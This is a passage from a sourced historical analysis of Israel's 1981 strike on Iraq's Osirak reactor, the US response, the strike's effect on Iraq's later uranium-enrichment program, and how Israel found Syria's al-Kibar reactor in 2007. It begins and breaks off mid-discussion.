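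| 31 May 1981 | The army chief moved the raid back a week because Begin was to meet the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, on 4 June. |
| 7 June 1981 | Israel bombed the reactor. |

The government had briefed Peres on the plan. The May date fell on the deciding round of the French presidential election, and Peres thought it the height of insensitivity to bomb a reactor staffed by French technicians that day. (Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the planned raid a week later, on 17 May, but the earlier date fits his objection better.) He expected François Mitterrand, a fellow socialist, to win and make the reactor militarily harmless. Time reports that he also warned a raid would leave Israel as isolated "as a lonely shrub in the desert".

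After the raid, Begin released the letter as proof that Peres had opposed the attack in principle. Peres replied that he had objected only to the date. The letter partly supports both claims, since its argument about Mitterrand was a reason to wait, but its warning about isolation applied to a raid on any date.

Mitterrand won and took office on 21 May. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he concluded that the existing contract with Iraq bound him. Israel bombed the reactor 17 days after his inauguration, so he had little time to renegotiate the contract or delay deliveries.

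On 22 May Weizman, the former defense minister, who considered the plan "adventurist", leaked word of it to an opposition member of parliament. At about the same time, Begin's office received two reports that Iraq could start the reactor as early as the first week of July. On 5 June, the day after he met Sadat, Begin ordered the strike.

### Why the start date was a deadline

In autumn 1980 Israeli military intelligence expected the reactor to start between July and November 1981, and the reports in May pointed to the beginning of that range. Lewis wrote that the US government agreed with Israel that the reactor could run as soon as workers installed some additional fuel, which had yet to arrive. He found Begin's claim of a "very narrow window" credible for anyone who accepted that an Iraqi bomb within one to three years was an unacceptable risk. But the fuel had to come from France, so the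 French government could still have delayed the start.

Iraq would have needed much more than a working reactor to build a usable bomb. Estimates of how long it would take ranged from one year, in the most alarming Israeli reports, to ten years, according to Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA. Time reported that American estimates ranged from two to ten years. None of these estimates meant that Israel had to strike by June 1981. Time also reported that almost no expert thought even the prospect of a bomb within a year met the legal definition of "imminent danger".

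Begin believed that Israel could not bomb the reactor once it was running, because the fallout would endanger Baghdad. He therefore could not wait to see whether Iraq would irradiate undeclared uranium or expel the inspectors, and had to decide when the evidence about its intentions was weakest.

The deadline was less sharp than Begin made it sound. Operators normally bring a new reactor to full power in stages, and radioactive fission products build up as it runs. At roughly 1 gram of uranium split per megawatt-day, a week of testing at one percent of Osirak's 40 MW would have left about 3 grams of fission products in the core. After 300 days at full power, the core would have produced about 12 kg. A raid in the first days would therefore have risked far less contamination than one a year later. But Israel would have had trouble persuading anyone that the dose was small after bombing a running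 reactor near a capital city.

### The election of 30 June

The Labor Party accused Begin of timing the raid for political gain. Its spokesman on the issue, former army chief of staff Mordechai Gur, claimed to have information that the reactor was further from completion than Begin had suggested, according to JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*. Gur argued that the raid could have waited until after the election, because Begin would have stayed in office for several months even if his party, Likud, had lost.

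Whether Gur was right depends on when the reactor was due to start. If it was September, Begin could have waited until July or August. If it was the first week of July, waiting until after the election would have left him a few days at most, with no room for another postponement.

The polls only weakly support the idea that Begin needed the raid to win. In January Likud had trailed Labor by 14 percent to 44, but a poll taken before the raid put it ahead by 38 to 33, according to Time. Begin's tough stance toward Syria, which had moved anti-aircraft missiles into Lebanon, had already helped him. Nine days before the election, The Christian Science Monitor's *Israeli poll shows gain for Begin after A-raid* reported a survey with Likud at 41 percent, a three-point rise that may be no more than sampling error.

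Likud won 48 seats to Labor's 47, so even a small effect from the raid could have decided which party finished first. But a gain in votes would not prove that Begin ordered the raid to win them. He was already ahead, and he could have lost the election if Iraq had shown captured Israeli pilots on television three weeks before the vote.

The postponed dates are better evidence against the charge. Begin won approval for the attack and set the first date in 1980, before the six-month campaign began. The army's chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, also gave the nuclear threat as the reason in a private letter (Eitan, 1981, *Letter from Israeli General Rafael Eitan to South African Minister Magnus Malan*). But Eitan had pressed for the raid and was not standing for election, so his letter is weak evidence of Begin's own calculations.

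The election could also have influenced Begin by giving him a second deadline, close to the first. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he expected to lose, believed Peres would be reluctant to strike, and wanted the reactor gone before Peres took office. The magazine also describes Peres as leading in the polls, which was no longer true by June. Still, Labor's huge lead in January would have given Begin reason to fear defeat while he was planning the raid.

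Lewis thought electoral considerations were "not totally absent" from the choice of that weekend, but he put more weight on Begin's wish to show Syria what might follow if it did not remove its missiles. The reactor's expected start is enough to explain a raid that summer, though the election may help explain why Begin did not postpone it again.

### Why Washington was surprised

Begin hid the date even from most of his ministers, and he gave Sadat no hint at their summit three days before the strike. His military aide invited the ministers to Begin's home for 5 p.m. on 7 June, and each believed he was the only guest. When they had gathered, Begin told them the aircraft were on their way to Iraq. Time reports that one minister assumed he meant Syria. Begin telephoned Lewis with the news that evening.

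The United States had plenty of warning that Israel might attack, though not of the date. After meeting Begin in July 1980, Lewis told Washington that Israel might act within six months, possibly with an air strike. The air strike came about eleven months after that meeting.

On 17 December he briefed Begin again, on instructions from Washington. He said the United States had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons, but believed that the program exceeded Iraq's apparent needs and was meant to give it the option of building them. He added that American and Israeli experts broadly agreed on how far Iraq had got, and that a hasty attack would severely set back peace in the Middle East. The two governments disagreed mainly about how much risk to accept and how long to keep trying diplomacy.

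Carter had lost the election by then, and his White House had become reluctant to keep Begin informed, for reasons Lewis could not discover. Officials told Lewis to report on the meeting only by letter. In the letter, he asked for permission to update Begin every two or three months and urged that someone brief the incoming administration.

Begin did not ask for further talks, and the Reagan administration did not offer any. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* reports that Lewis also contacted Reagan's transition team, but that his warnings were lost or dismissed. The new secretary of state, Alexander Haig, did not work closely with many of the department's career diplomats, which made it harder for such a warning to reach senior officials.

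While Reagan and his senior advisers did not know how strongly Lewis had warned of an attack, other parts of the US government were helping Israel to watch the reactor. The two countries' intelligence services continued to exchange information about it, and William Casey, the new director of the CIA, gave Israel almost unlimited access to satellite images of the site.

Reagan showed how little he knew when he met the Israeli ambassador, Ephraim Evron, on 11 June. According to the Israeli record, *Telegram from Washington Embassy to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 'Evron-the President'* (Ben-Zur, 1981), Evron explained that the US government had already asked France and Italy, without success, not to supply Iraq with nuclear fuel. Reagan replied that if the United States had known of the danger, it would have asked France to withhold the fuel.

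Four days later, Reagan's national security adviser, Richard Allen, sent him a summary of the exchanges under Carter. Feith (1981), a member of Allen's staff, had drafted the summary, *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor*. It advised Reagan to choose his public words with this history in mind, or Israel might issue "accurate contradictions".

The Wilson Center article suggests that Begin probably took Washington's silence as consent. Lewis wrote only that the lapse in the talks "may have contributed" to the decision. Further talks might have changed the date of the strike or reduced the diplomatic damage, but they probably would not have saved the reactor, because the earlier talks had left Lewis with "no doubt" that Israel would destroy it before it began operating.

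### Admission, condemnation and penalties

Begin's spokesman had a statement about the raid ready, but was to hold it until news of the attack came out elsewhere. On 8 June Amman Radio described the raid as a joint Israeli and Iranian operation, and Israel then gave its own version. At a press conference on 9 June, Begin said Israel had "nothing to apologize for". In 2007, by contrast, Israel said nothing after bombing the Syrian reactor.

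The Israeli government said in its *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981) that it had chosen a Sunday for the strike so that the foreign experts would be away, and claimed that none were hurt. Their day off was actually Friday, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Most had left work before the bombs fell, but a French technician died.

On 19 June the UN Security Council voted 15–0, with the United States in favor, to condemn the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. *Resolution 487* (1981) called the raid a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system. It noted that Iraq had joined the NPT and Israel had not, and called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards. It also declared Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress", without naming a sum, and imposed no sanctions. Israel still keeps its reactor at Dimona outside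 IAEA safeguards.

The United States intended this mild outcome. On 12 June Reagan had approved Haig's plan to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Osirak Air Raid*. In September 1981 the IAEA's member states suspended technical assistance to Israel. When they rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials a year later, the United States walked out and did not return until February 1983, by which time Israel's status was clear. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* describes the IAEA dispute.

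The United States had ways to punish Israel, which had agreed to use the American aircraft in the strike only for defense. Pentagon officials reportedly listed cuts in economic aid and a halt to military sales among the possible responses, according to the Israeli Embassy in Washington's *Telegram from Washington Embassy to Foreign Office* (1981). JTA's *Pundits Ponder Next Move by Reagan Administration* reports that Haig told Congress a "substantial violation" of the arms agreement "may have occurred".

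The administration suspended delivery of four F-16 fighters due to leave on 12 June. Reagan told Evron that this was the least the law required and that he was not reassessing relations with Israel. Allen then advised Reagan that he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken American law and could treat the raid as a political question.

Begin and a State Department envoy, Robert McFarlane, later said in a joint statement that the two governments had clarified their "misunderstanding". Begin's office denied that Israel had promised to consider American interests before using American weapons again, according to JTA's *Israel Denies Any Commitment to the U.S. Beyond Joint Statement*. Deliveries of the F-16s resumed on 1 September, less than three months after the raid.

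## Did the strike stop Iraq's bomb program or speed it up?

The strike ended Iraq's hopes of getting plutonium from Osirak, and within months Saddam Hussein began a secret program to enrich uranium instead. Iraq still had no bomb in January 1991, when an American-led coalition attacked it for invading Kuwait. Defenders of the strike largely credit it for that. Critics answer that Osirak would not have produced a bomb by then anyway, and that the strike persuaded Saddam to start a real weapons program.

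In a classified assessment on 17 August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch concluded that the bombing had "set back temporarily" Iraq's nuclear research by limiting its access to material and technical help, but might also have "heightened Iraq's interest" in nuclear weapons. Daragahi (2021) quotes the assessment in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor*.

### Saddam's decision

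When Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was a prisoner of the regime, held since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. In September 1981 Saddam brought him back to work on the nuclear program, which Jafar later ran. The political scientist Dan Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, draws on the memoirs of Iraqi scientists, including Jafar. In their account, Saddam complained that Israel could have nuclear weapons while Iraq could not, and told Jafar that "from today" Iraq's goal was to get something that would deter Israel.

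Jafar also persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the NPT. He argued that leaving would look like proof of Iraq's intentions: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins, and foreign governments could conclude that the danger had passed.

The new program started small. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, traced the program's growth in *Nuclear* (2004), part of its report. In January 1982 Iraq's atomic energy commission set up an office to study enrichment, with a staff of several hundred at most. It spent much of the next five years on gaseous diffusion, a method that pushes uranium gas through barriers with microscopic holes, and abandoned it in 1987.

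Iraq took its first serious steps toward building plants and a weapon only in 1987, near the end of its war with Iran. In April a team under Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, began to study what a weapons program would require. Iraq began building a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya late that year and a weapons complex at Al Athir in August 1988. In January 1989 most of the effort was given the cover name Petrochemical Project 3, or PC-3, with Jafar in charge. A separate group, which reported to Kamel, worked on centrifuges.

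Saddam made his decision within three months of the strike, but Iraq did not start building on a large scale for another six years. The strike explains the decision well but the 1987 expansion less well, because by then Iraq had been fighting Iran for almost seven years and had other reasons to want a bomb.

### How Iraq enriched uranium

The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* explains that enrichment is difficult because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are almost identical chemically. Engineers have to separate them using the small difference in their mass.

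Iraq's largest investment was in electromagnetic isotope separation. The machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a curve. Lighter atoms curve more tightly. For atoms with the same charge and energy, the radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of the mass:

radius for uranium-238 ÷ radius for uranium-235 = √(238 ÷ 235) ≈ 1.006

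The heavier atoms therefore follow a path about 0.6 percent wider. After a half circle with a radius of 1 metre, the two streams are about 13 mm apart, far enough for separate containers to catch them.

The United States used this method during the Second World War to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Each machine handled very little uranium and used a lot of electricity, so the United States then switched to cheaper methods. The method's age helped Iraq, because much of the science was public and Iraqi factories could make many of the parts.

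A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only a little, so engineers link hundreds or thousands in a cascade, where each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. Centrifuges need much less power and space than electromagnetic machines but are harder to build. The Iraq Survey Group reports that Iraq's centrifuge work went slowly until August 1988, when German engineers brought European designs to Baghdad.

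Both methods were easier to hide than Osirak. The reactor came with a French contractor, French staff, imported fuel and a safeguards agreement, all of which gave outsiders a view of the work. Iraq built the enrichment plants without declaring them. It supplied them with uranium from its own mines and from Brazil, Portugal and Niger, and did not report all of this uranium to the IAEA. An electromagnetic plant is large and uses a lot of power, but the same is true of many ordinary factories.

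Iraq also tried to make the program harder to bomb. Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector whom Reiter cites, claims that the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their factories and mask the heat that reconnaissance might detect. The British journalists Shyam Bhatia and Daniel McGrory argue that Saddam learned from the raid to divide the work among hundreds of research units and hide them, according to a review of their book in The Washington Times (2000).

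### The figures of 7,000 people and $10 billion

Critics who claim the strike backfired often compare the staff and funding of Iraq's nuclear program before and after the attack. Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) reports that Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, repeated the figures in the debate about bombing Iran.

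Reiter's sources are Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Khidir Hamza, the scientist who defected in the 1990s. CNN aired the interview, transcribed as *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003), about six weeks before the United States invaded Iraq. Hamza used it to support an American-led war to remove Saddam, so he had a reason to make the bomb program sound large.

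Others who knew the program have questioned Hamza's reliability. Hussein Kamel called him a "professional liar". David Albright, a former inspector who once co-wrote an article with Hamza, concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences. Reiter reports both criticisms and notes that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, defended Hamza. Jafar was better placed to know the size of the program because he ran most of it.

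The staff figures fit the other evidence reasonably well. The Iraq Survey Group puts the enrichment office at no more than several hundred people in 1982 and the whole program at several thousand by early 1991. The journalist Bob Woodward puts PC-3's staff at 5,000, according to +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*. PC-3 did not include the centrifuge group, so 7,000 for the whole program is plausible.

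But the comparison makes Iraq's reaction look faster and more deliberate than it was. The larger number describes the program near its peak, about a decade after the strike. It also probably includes many people who were not scientists, since the Iraq Survey Group refers only to "personnel". Part of the growth came from the change of method. French companies did much of the skilled work on the reactor Iraq bought from France, but enriching uranium at home required Iraqi designers, machinists and builders. Iraq would therefore have needed far more people even if Saddam had wanted the bomb no more than before.

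The spending figures are harder to check. Hamza described both sums as investments, so they are totals rather than annual budgets. Spread over nine years, $10 billion would average about $1.1 billion a year. Iraq paid for part of the work in dinars, whose official exchange rate was far above their market value, so the dollar total depends heavily on the rate used. The $10 billion figure is best treated as an insider's rough estimate.

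### What foreign governments missed

In June 1983, the CIA wrote that Iraq's weapons program "depends critically on the foreign supply of a nuclear reactor". Reiter points out that the agency was discussing the plutonium route. But Iraq's enrichment office had already been working for almost a year and a half.

According to the Iraq Survey Group, foreign governments learned of some of Iraq's centrifuge work before 1991, but not its full extent. They knew far less about the electromagnetic program. During the 1991 war, coalition aircraft bombed nearly all of Iraq's key nuclear sites, including Tarmiya. Yet the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls the discovery of the electromagnetic program the biggest shock of the inspections that followed. The coalition had evidently destroyed much of the plant at Tarmiya without understanding what Iraq was doing there. It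 also damaged Al Athir, and learned only afterwards that Iraq had planned to assemble weapons there. It neither found nor attacked the centrifuge laboratory at Rashidiya or the centrifuge factory planned at Al Furat.

The inspectors found what the intelligence agencies had missed because the Security Council gave them much wider powers after the war. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, concealed how large the program was. At the end of May, Kamel ordered his staff to collect the documents and equipment that showed treaty violations, and the staff hid them. In June and July, inspectors seized parts of the electromagnetic machines, and Iraq admitted that it had a large enrichment program.

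Inspectors also learned that Iraq had secretly produced about six grams of plutonium, according to a United Nations inspection report. That is less than a thousandth of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, but it shows that Iraq was willing to break its safeguards commitments and could do so undetected on a very small scale. It is weak evidence about whether Iraq could have hidden the production of several kilograms at Osirak, where many French technicians worked.

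### The crash program of 1990

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq tried to make one bomb quickly from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Outsiders learned of this "crash program" only after Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

Iraq had about 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent, which France had supplied in 1980, and about 14 kg enriched to 80 percent. It planned to extract the uranium from the fuel chemically and use about 50 centrifuges to raise the 80 percent material to 93 percent.

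The French uranium was the Osirak fuel that Israel had warned about in 1981, and the strike did not remove it. France had secretly irradiated the fuel before delivery as a precaution, but this protection was weaker ten years later because much of the radioactivity from a short irradiation would have decayed. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also reports that Iraq planned to process irradiated as well as fresh fuel.

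According to FAS, Iraq was ready by January 1991 to start recovering uranium from the fuel of its Soviet-designed research reactor. But it had only one working centrifuge, on a test stand, and had not mastered production of the uranium gas that centrifuges need. Its weapon design was also unfinished. Some UN inspectors thought Iraq could have assembled a device by mid-1991. Reiter thinks it would have taken longer, and the Iraq Survey Group's list of obstacles supports him.

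The long-term program was further from producing a weapon but could have produced more weapons. The electromagnetic equipment at Tarmiya had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium, and a bomb needs kilograms. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) estimates that Iraq would still have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

| Who made the estimate | What Iraq would have had | When |
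|---|---|---|
| Some UN inspectors | One device made from safeguarded fuel | Mid-1991 at the earliest |
| The Washington Institute | One or two weapons made from safeguarded fuel | 1991 at the earliest |
| Jafar | Enough uranium for one bomb, using centrifuges | 1993 or 1994 |
| Albright | Enough uranium for two bombs, using both methods | 1995 |
| The Washington Institute | A small arsenal from the long-term program | Mid-1990s |

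Jafar and Albright estimated when Iraq would have had the material, but a usable weapon might have taken longer. All the estimates also assume that Iraq would have solved its remaining problems on schedule. Iraq spent years on gaseous diffusion in the 1980s and then gave it up, which suggests that the estimated dates are too early.

### The case that the strike backfired

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, makes the most careful case against the strike, drawing partly on interviews with Iraqi scientists. She describes the pre-1981 effort as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). In her view, the reactor was meant to teach Iraqi scientists skills they would need if Iraq later obtained a better plutonium reactor outside safeguards. She concludes that the strike triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before, though she accepts that it forced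 Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

She differs on that second finding from Reiter, who denies that the strike caused any substantial delay. He thinks that Osirak's design, the inspectors and French control of the fuel would have kept Iraq from making enough plutonium there. He cites an estimate that Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times to make plutonium for a single bomb.

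Braut-Hegghammer writes that by 1991 Iraq stood "on the threshold" of a nuclear weapons capability. The evidence supports this if the phrase means that Iraq had the people, buildings and designs for an enrichment industry. Only the most alarming estimates of the crash program support the stronger reading, that Iraq was months away from a bomb.

### The case that the strike worked

Jeremy Tamsett, who in Reiter's view makes the best case for the strike, points out that Iraq had no bomb in 1991. He argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch to enrichment, where it could not solve its supply, scientific and engineering problems in time. Enrichment also took money and talent that Iraq might have used for secret plutonium reactors.

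Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, argues that the raid only delayed the program, but that this was "just enough of a delay" to keep Saddam from having a bomb during the wars with Iran and the coalition. The sanctions and inspections after 1991, he says, then kept Saddam from ever getting one. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary during the 1991 war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making "our job easier".

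Defenders of the strike disagree about how long it delayed an Iraqi bomb. Peter Ford's thesis *Israel's Attack On OSIRAQ* puts the delay at five to ten years at least, while Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed up to 15. Nobody can measure the delay directly, because nobody knows when Iraq would have built a bomb with Osirak intact.

### What would Iraq have done without the strike?

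Defenders who credit the strike with preventing an Iraqi bomb by 1991 have to show that Iraq would probably have built one by then if Osirak had survived. Saddam would have had to order plutonium production early in the 1980s, and Iraq would have had to hide it from French staff and inspectors or continue after they objected. Iraq would also have needed enough fuel, a way to extract the plutonium and a finished weapon design.

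The evidence makes that combination unlikely. In late 1979 the Iraqis estimated that Osirak could make about 2 kg of plutonium a year, or enough for one bomb every four years by the IAEA's measure. France reportedly planned to let Iraq hold at most 24 kg of fuel, and French personnel were due to stay until 1989. If Iraq had then expelled the inspectors while holding that much fuel, Warren Donnelly's assumptions imply a yield of less than 4 kg of plutonium, too little even for the sophisticated bomb he considered.

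Weapon design also poses a problem for the strike's defenders. Reiter notes that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not fully solved the problems with the explosive lenses, which compress the core, or the device that starts the chain reaction. A plutonium bomb would have raised similar problems. Defenders can reply that Iraq would have worked on them sooner if it had expected to have plutonium, but this assumes a more determined program in 1981 than most Iraqi accounts describe.

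Hamza's testimony does not settle the matter, because both sides can quote it, which is a good reason for neither to rely on it. When a CNN host suggested that an intact Osirak would have given Iraq a bomb by 1991, he answered that Iraq was going to have one "anyway", by 1990. In the same interview he said that it was difficult to cheat with the reactor, that the reactor would have made much less plutonium than Israel assumed, and that the later secret program would have made six bombs a year.

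Defenders of the strike have a better argument based on the reactor's fuel. If Osirak had survived, France might have delivered a second load before August 1990. Iraq would then have had about 24 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent for its crash program, close to the IAEA's threshold of 25 kg, and would have had little need for the centrifuges. But some of that fuel would have been in a working reactor, partly used up and intensely radioactive. France might also have sent Caramel, a low-enriched substitute, instead. It decided in December 1981 to require Caramel for any rebuilt reactor, but it is uncertain whether it would have done so if Israel had not bombed the first one.

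Critics also have to assume that Saddam would have let the program drift without the strike. His earlier conduct gives some reason to doubt this. In September 1975 he publicly called the French purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". The captured Iraqi records also show that he was interested in a bomb in the late 1970s. Iraq began buying large quantities of uranium in 1979, and Hamza claims in his memoir that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon that December.

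Other evidence supports the critics. Jafar and his colleague Imad Khadduri both say the weapons program began after the strike. Saddam also kept Jafar, his leading nuclear physicist, locked up until September 1981, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent effort to build a bomb. Physics Today reports that Iraqi officials told inspectors after the 1991 war that the Israeli bombing had led to their secret program. The officials had an interest in blaming Israel, but the timing of Jafar's return supports their account.

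The war with Iran makes the effect of the strike especially hard to isolate. The war began nine months before the strike, and the Iranian revolution had already increased Iraq's interest in a bomb. The Iraq Survey Group says that Iraq formally took up enrichment "not long after" the war started, but also that the loss of Osirak "compelled" a more secret enrichment program. Saddam would probably have sought a bomb at some point in the 1980s even if Israel had not attacked. The strike seems to have made him organize the work better and start earlier, but Iraqi sources do not show how many years earlier.

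### Delay, change of route and loss of visibility

Part of the dispute comes from treating three effects of the strike as one. An attack can delay a program, change its technical route, and make it harder for outsiders to see, and the evidence for each effect is different.

The delay is the least certain of the strike's effects. The strike removed the danger Israel most feared in June 1981, a working reactor that it would no longer dare to bomb. But if Osirak was years from yielding enough plutonium for a bomb, destroying it may not have delayed the date by which Iraq could have built one. Any delay also mattered only because of what happened before it ended. The Arms Control Association credits UN sanctions, the coalition's bombing and the inspections with stopping Iraq's progress, and all of them followed the invasion of Kuwait. Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade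 Kuwait nine years later.

Iraq's shift from plutonium to enriched uranium after the strike is well established. France declined to rebuild Osirak, and in 1985 Iraq began Project 182, a plan for a secret plutonium reactor that would have reused parts from the bombed one. Iraq abandoned the plan in 1988, apparently because enrichment was competing for the same resources, and the IAEA later found that the work had never gone beyond theoretical studies. Setting up enrichment took longer than buying a reactor, but Iraq expected it to yield more bomb material eventually. Albright estimates that by 1997 Iraq could have been making 55 kg of enriched uranium a year, enough for three bombs. A reactor of Osirak's size, devoted entirely to plutonium and supplied with all the fuel it needed, would have produced enough for roughly one bomb a year.

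It is also well established that outsiders could see less of Iraq's nuclear program after the strike, although the strike was not the only cause. Iraq could have built secret enrichment plants while French engineers ran Osirak, and good safeguards at the reactor might have encouraged it to do so. But the strike removed the French staff and left Iraq with a ruined reactor to show inspectors. In her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer warns that such attacks can create "a false sense of security" abroad.

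Before the strike, Israeli analysts could follow the construction of Osirak in detail. In 1991 the coalition bombed Iraq for about six weeks, with far more aircraft than Israel had used, and never found the laboratory at Rashidiya.

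## How was Syria's hidden reactor found, and what stayed uncertain?

Israel discovered Syria's reactor at al-Kibar only in March 2007, when the building was nearly finished. The proof was photographs from a Syrian official's computer. Osirak, by contrast, had been a public project, though Israel had to guess its purpose. American analysts soon agreed that the photographs showed a reactor, but they rated the evidence for a weapons program as weak, mainly because they could not find a plant to extract the plutonium. In 2026 inspectors confirmed the reactor and verified tonnes of fuel that the Americans had not located in 2007. They have not reported a working plant for extracting plutonium.

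### Years of weak signals

In the 1990s, President Hafez al-Assad openly tried to buy research reactors from Argentina and Russia, but the deals fell through under American pressure, according to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), a New Yorker article based on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. North Korea, which already sold Assad missiles, was more willing. *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, in Arms Control Today, reports that American intelligence officials later dated the nuclear cooperation to "probably as early as 1997", though they based that date on information they began collecting only in 2001.

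Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA from 2006 to 2009, described those early reports as scattered and ambiguous while discussing his memoir in Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*. In 2004 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images for the US government, noticed a large building in the desert near the Euphrates. Its analysts could not tell what the building was for and marked it "enigmatic". The same year, American eavesdroppers picked up coded transmissions from the area to North Korea but could not break the code.

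The building looked ordinary from above, and Hayden compared it to a Walmart store. American officials later said the Syrians had added curtain walls and false roofs to hide its shape.

Israel spent heavily on watching Syria but missed the project for years. For a long time its analysts believed that Syria considered its chemical weapons enough to counter Israel's presumed nuclear weapons. Bashar al-Assad, who succeeded his father in 2000, was convinced that Israel listened to every telephone call in the country. The general in charge of the project, Muhammad Suleiman, therefore sent his orders in wax-sealed envelopes carried by motorcycle couriers, and kept the reactor secret even from the army's chief of staff. This left Israeli intelligence with far less to intercept than at Osirak. One former Israeli intelligence chief told Ynet that missing the reactor was a failure on the scale of the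 surprise attack of October 1973.

Accounts differ on when Israel became suspicious. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Israeli army and the CIA worked together on intelligence about the site in 2004. Makovsky writes that Israel began to detect signs of renewed nuclear activity toward the end of 2006.

After Israel acknowledged the strike in 2018, former officials argued in public over who deserved credit for the discovery. Veterans of Military Intelligence say that their analysts suspected a reactor first and had to push a doubtful Mossad to look for proof. Mossad veterans emphasize that anyone had only a suspicion until their agents brought back the photographs. Both claims can be true, since the analysts turned out to be right but what they had in 2006 would probably not have persuaded a government to go to war. The doubters also had some reason to think Syria was content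 with its chemical arsenal.

### The photographs

In early March 2007, Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, was in Vienna for a meeting of the IAEA's board. According to Makovsky, Mossad agents entered his home there while he was out and copied material from his computer in less than an hour. The German magazine Der Spiegel places the theft in London. Either way, the Mossad obtained about three dozen color photographs taken inside the mysterious building in Syria, some showing North Korean workers. On 8 March the Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, presented the findings to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert.

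Dagan took copies of the pictures to Hayden in April. The Mossad knew a good deal about Syria but almost nothing about North Korea's side of the arrangement, so Dagan asked the CIA to compare the pictures with what the agency knew. He did not say where the pictures came from. Hayden trusted him, but suspected that Dagan also wanted American intelligence to endorse Israel's view before the White House decided what to do.

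President George W. Bush told his intelligence chiefs to be sure of the evidence and to keep the matter secret. Hayden noticed that the orders conflicted, because checking the evidence properly meant telling more people, any of whom might leak it.

The checks were thorough for such a small group. CIA analysts built three-dimensional computer models of the building from the photographs, and both the photographs and the models matched American satellite images. Imagery analysts and nuclear experts from the Department of Energy also judged the pictures valid. The CIA's specialists thought someone might have altered the writing on the side of a truck in one photograph, but they found nothing wrong with the rest.

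Hayden then gave the material to a "red team" of analysts who were new to the case and told them to argue that the building was not a reactor. They concluded that if it wasn't a reactor, it was a fake one. Deception was still possible but implausible, because Syria would have had to invite an attack on itself by building a full-size decoy in the desert, disguising it, and waiting for an enemy to steal pictures of it.

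### Why the likeness to Yongbyon mattered

Yongbyon is North Korea's main nuclear center. A small reactor there made the plutonium for the country's first bombs, and the building in the photographs closely resembled that reactor.

Atoms release neutrons when they split, but these neutrons move too fast to split more uranium-235 efficiently. Most reactors therefore contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. Osirak used ordinary water, which absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel has to be enriched. Graphite absorbs far fewer, so a large enough stack of it can sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium. At Yongbyon, operators cool the stack by blowing carbon dioxide through it. A state with such a reactor can make plutonium without an enrichment plant or a foreign fuel supplier. Iraq had also wanted one before it settled for Osirak.

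Operators load the fuel and insert the control rods through vertical channels in the graphite. The spacing of the channels depends on how far neutrons must travel to slow down, and their number depends partly on the reactor's intended power. An ordinary factory has no use for a grid of channels like this. In April 2008 the US government released a video about the reactor, and Michigan Public (2008) broadcast parts of it. The narrator points out that the tube openings on top of the Syrian and North Korean reactors are arranged similarly.

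Yongbyon follows a British design from the 1950s, and the outlines of that design had long been public, so Syria could have copied the British original. But American officials said that only North Korea had built a reactor of this type in the previous 35 years, and the photographs showed North Koreans. Another picture in the video shows the head of Yongbyon's fuel manufacturing plant standing beside Othman on a street in Syria, with a Syrian license plate visible behind them. American diplomats recognized the North Korean because they had met him at international talks.

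The reactor's design was also evidence of its purpose, though only by elimination. American officials said it was not set up to produce electricity and was poorly suited to research, which left plutonium as the likely product. In September 2026, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the reactor "very efficient" at producing material for weapons, according to *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026).

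Analysts usually put the reactor's thermal power at about 25 MW. The formula applied earlier to Osirak then gives, for 300 days at full power:

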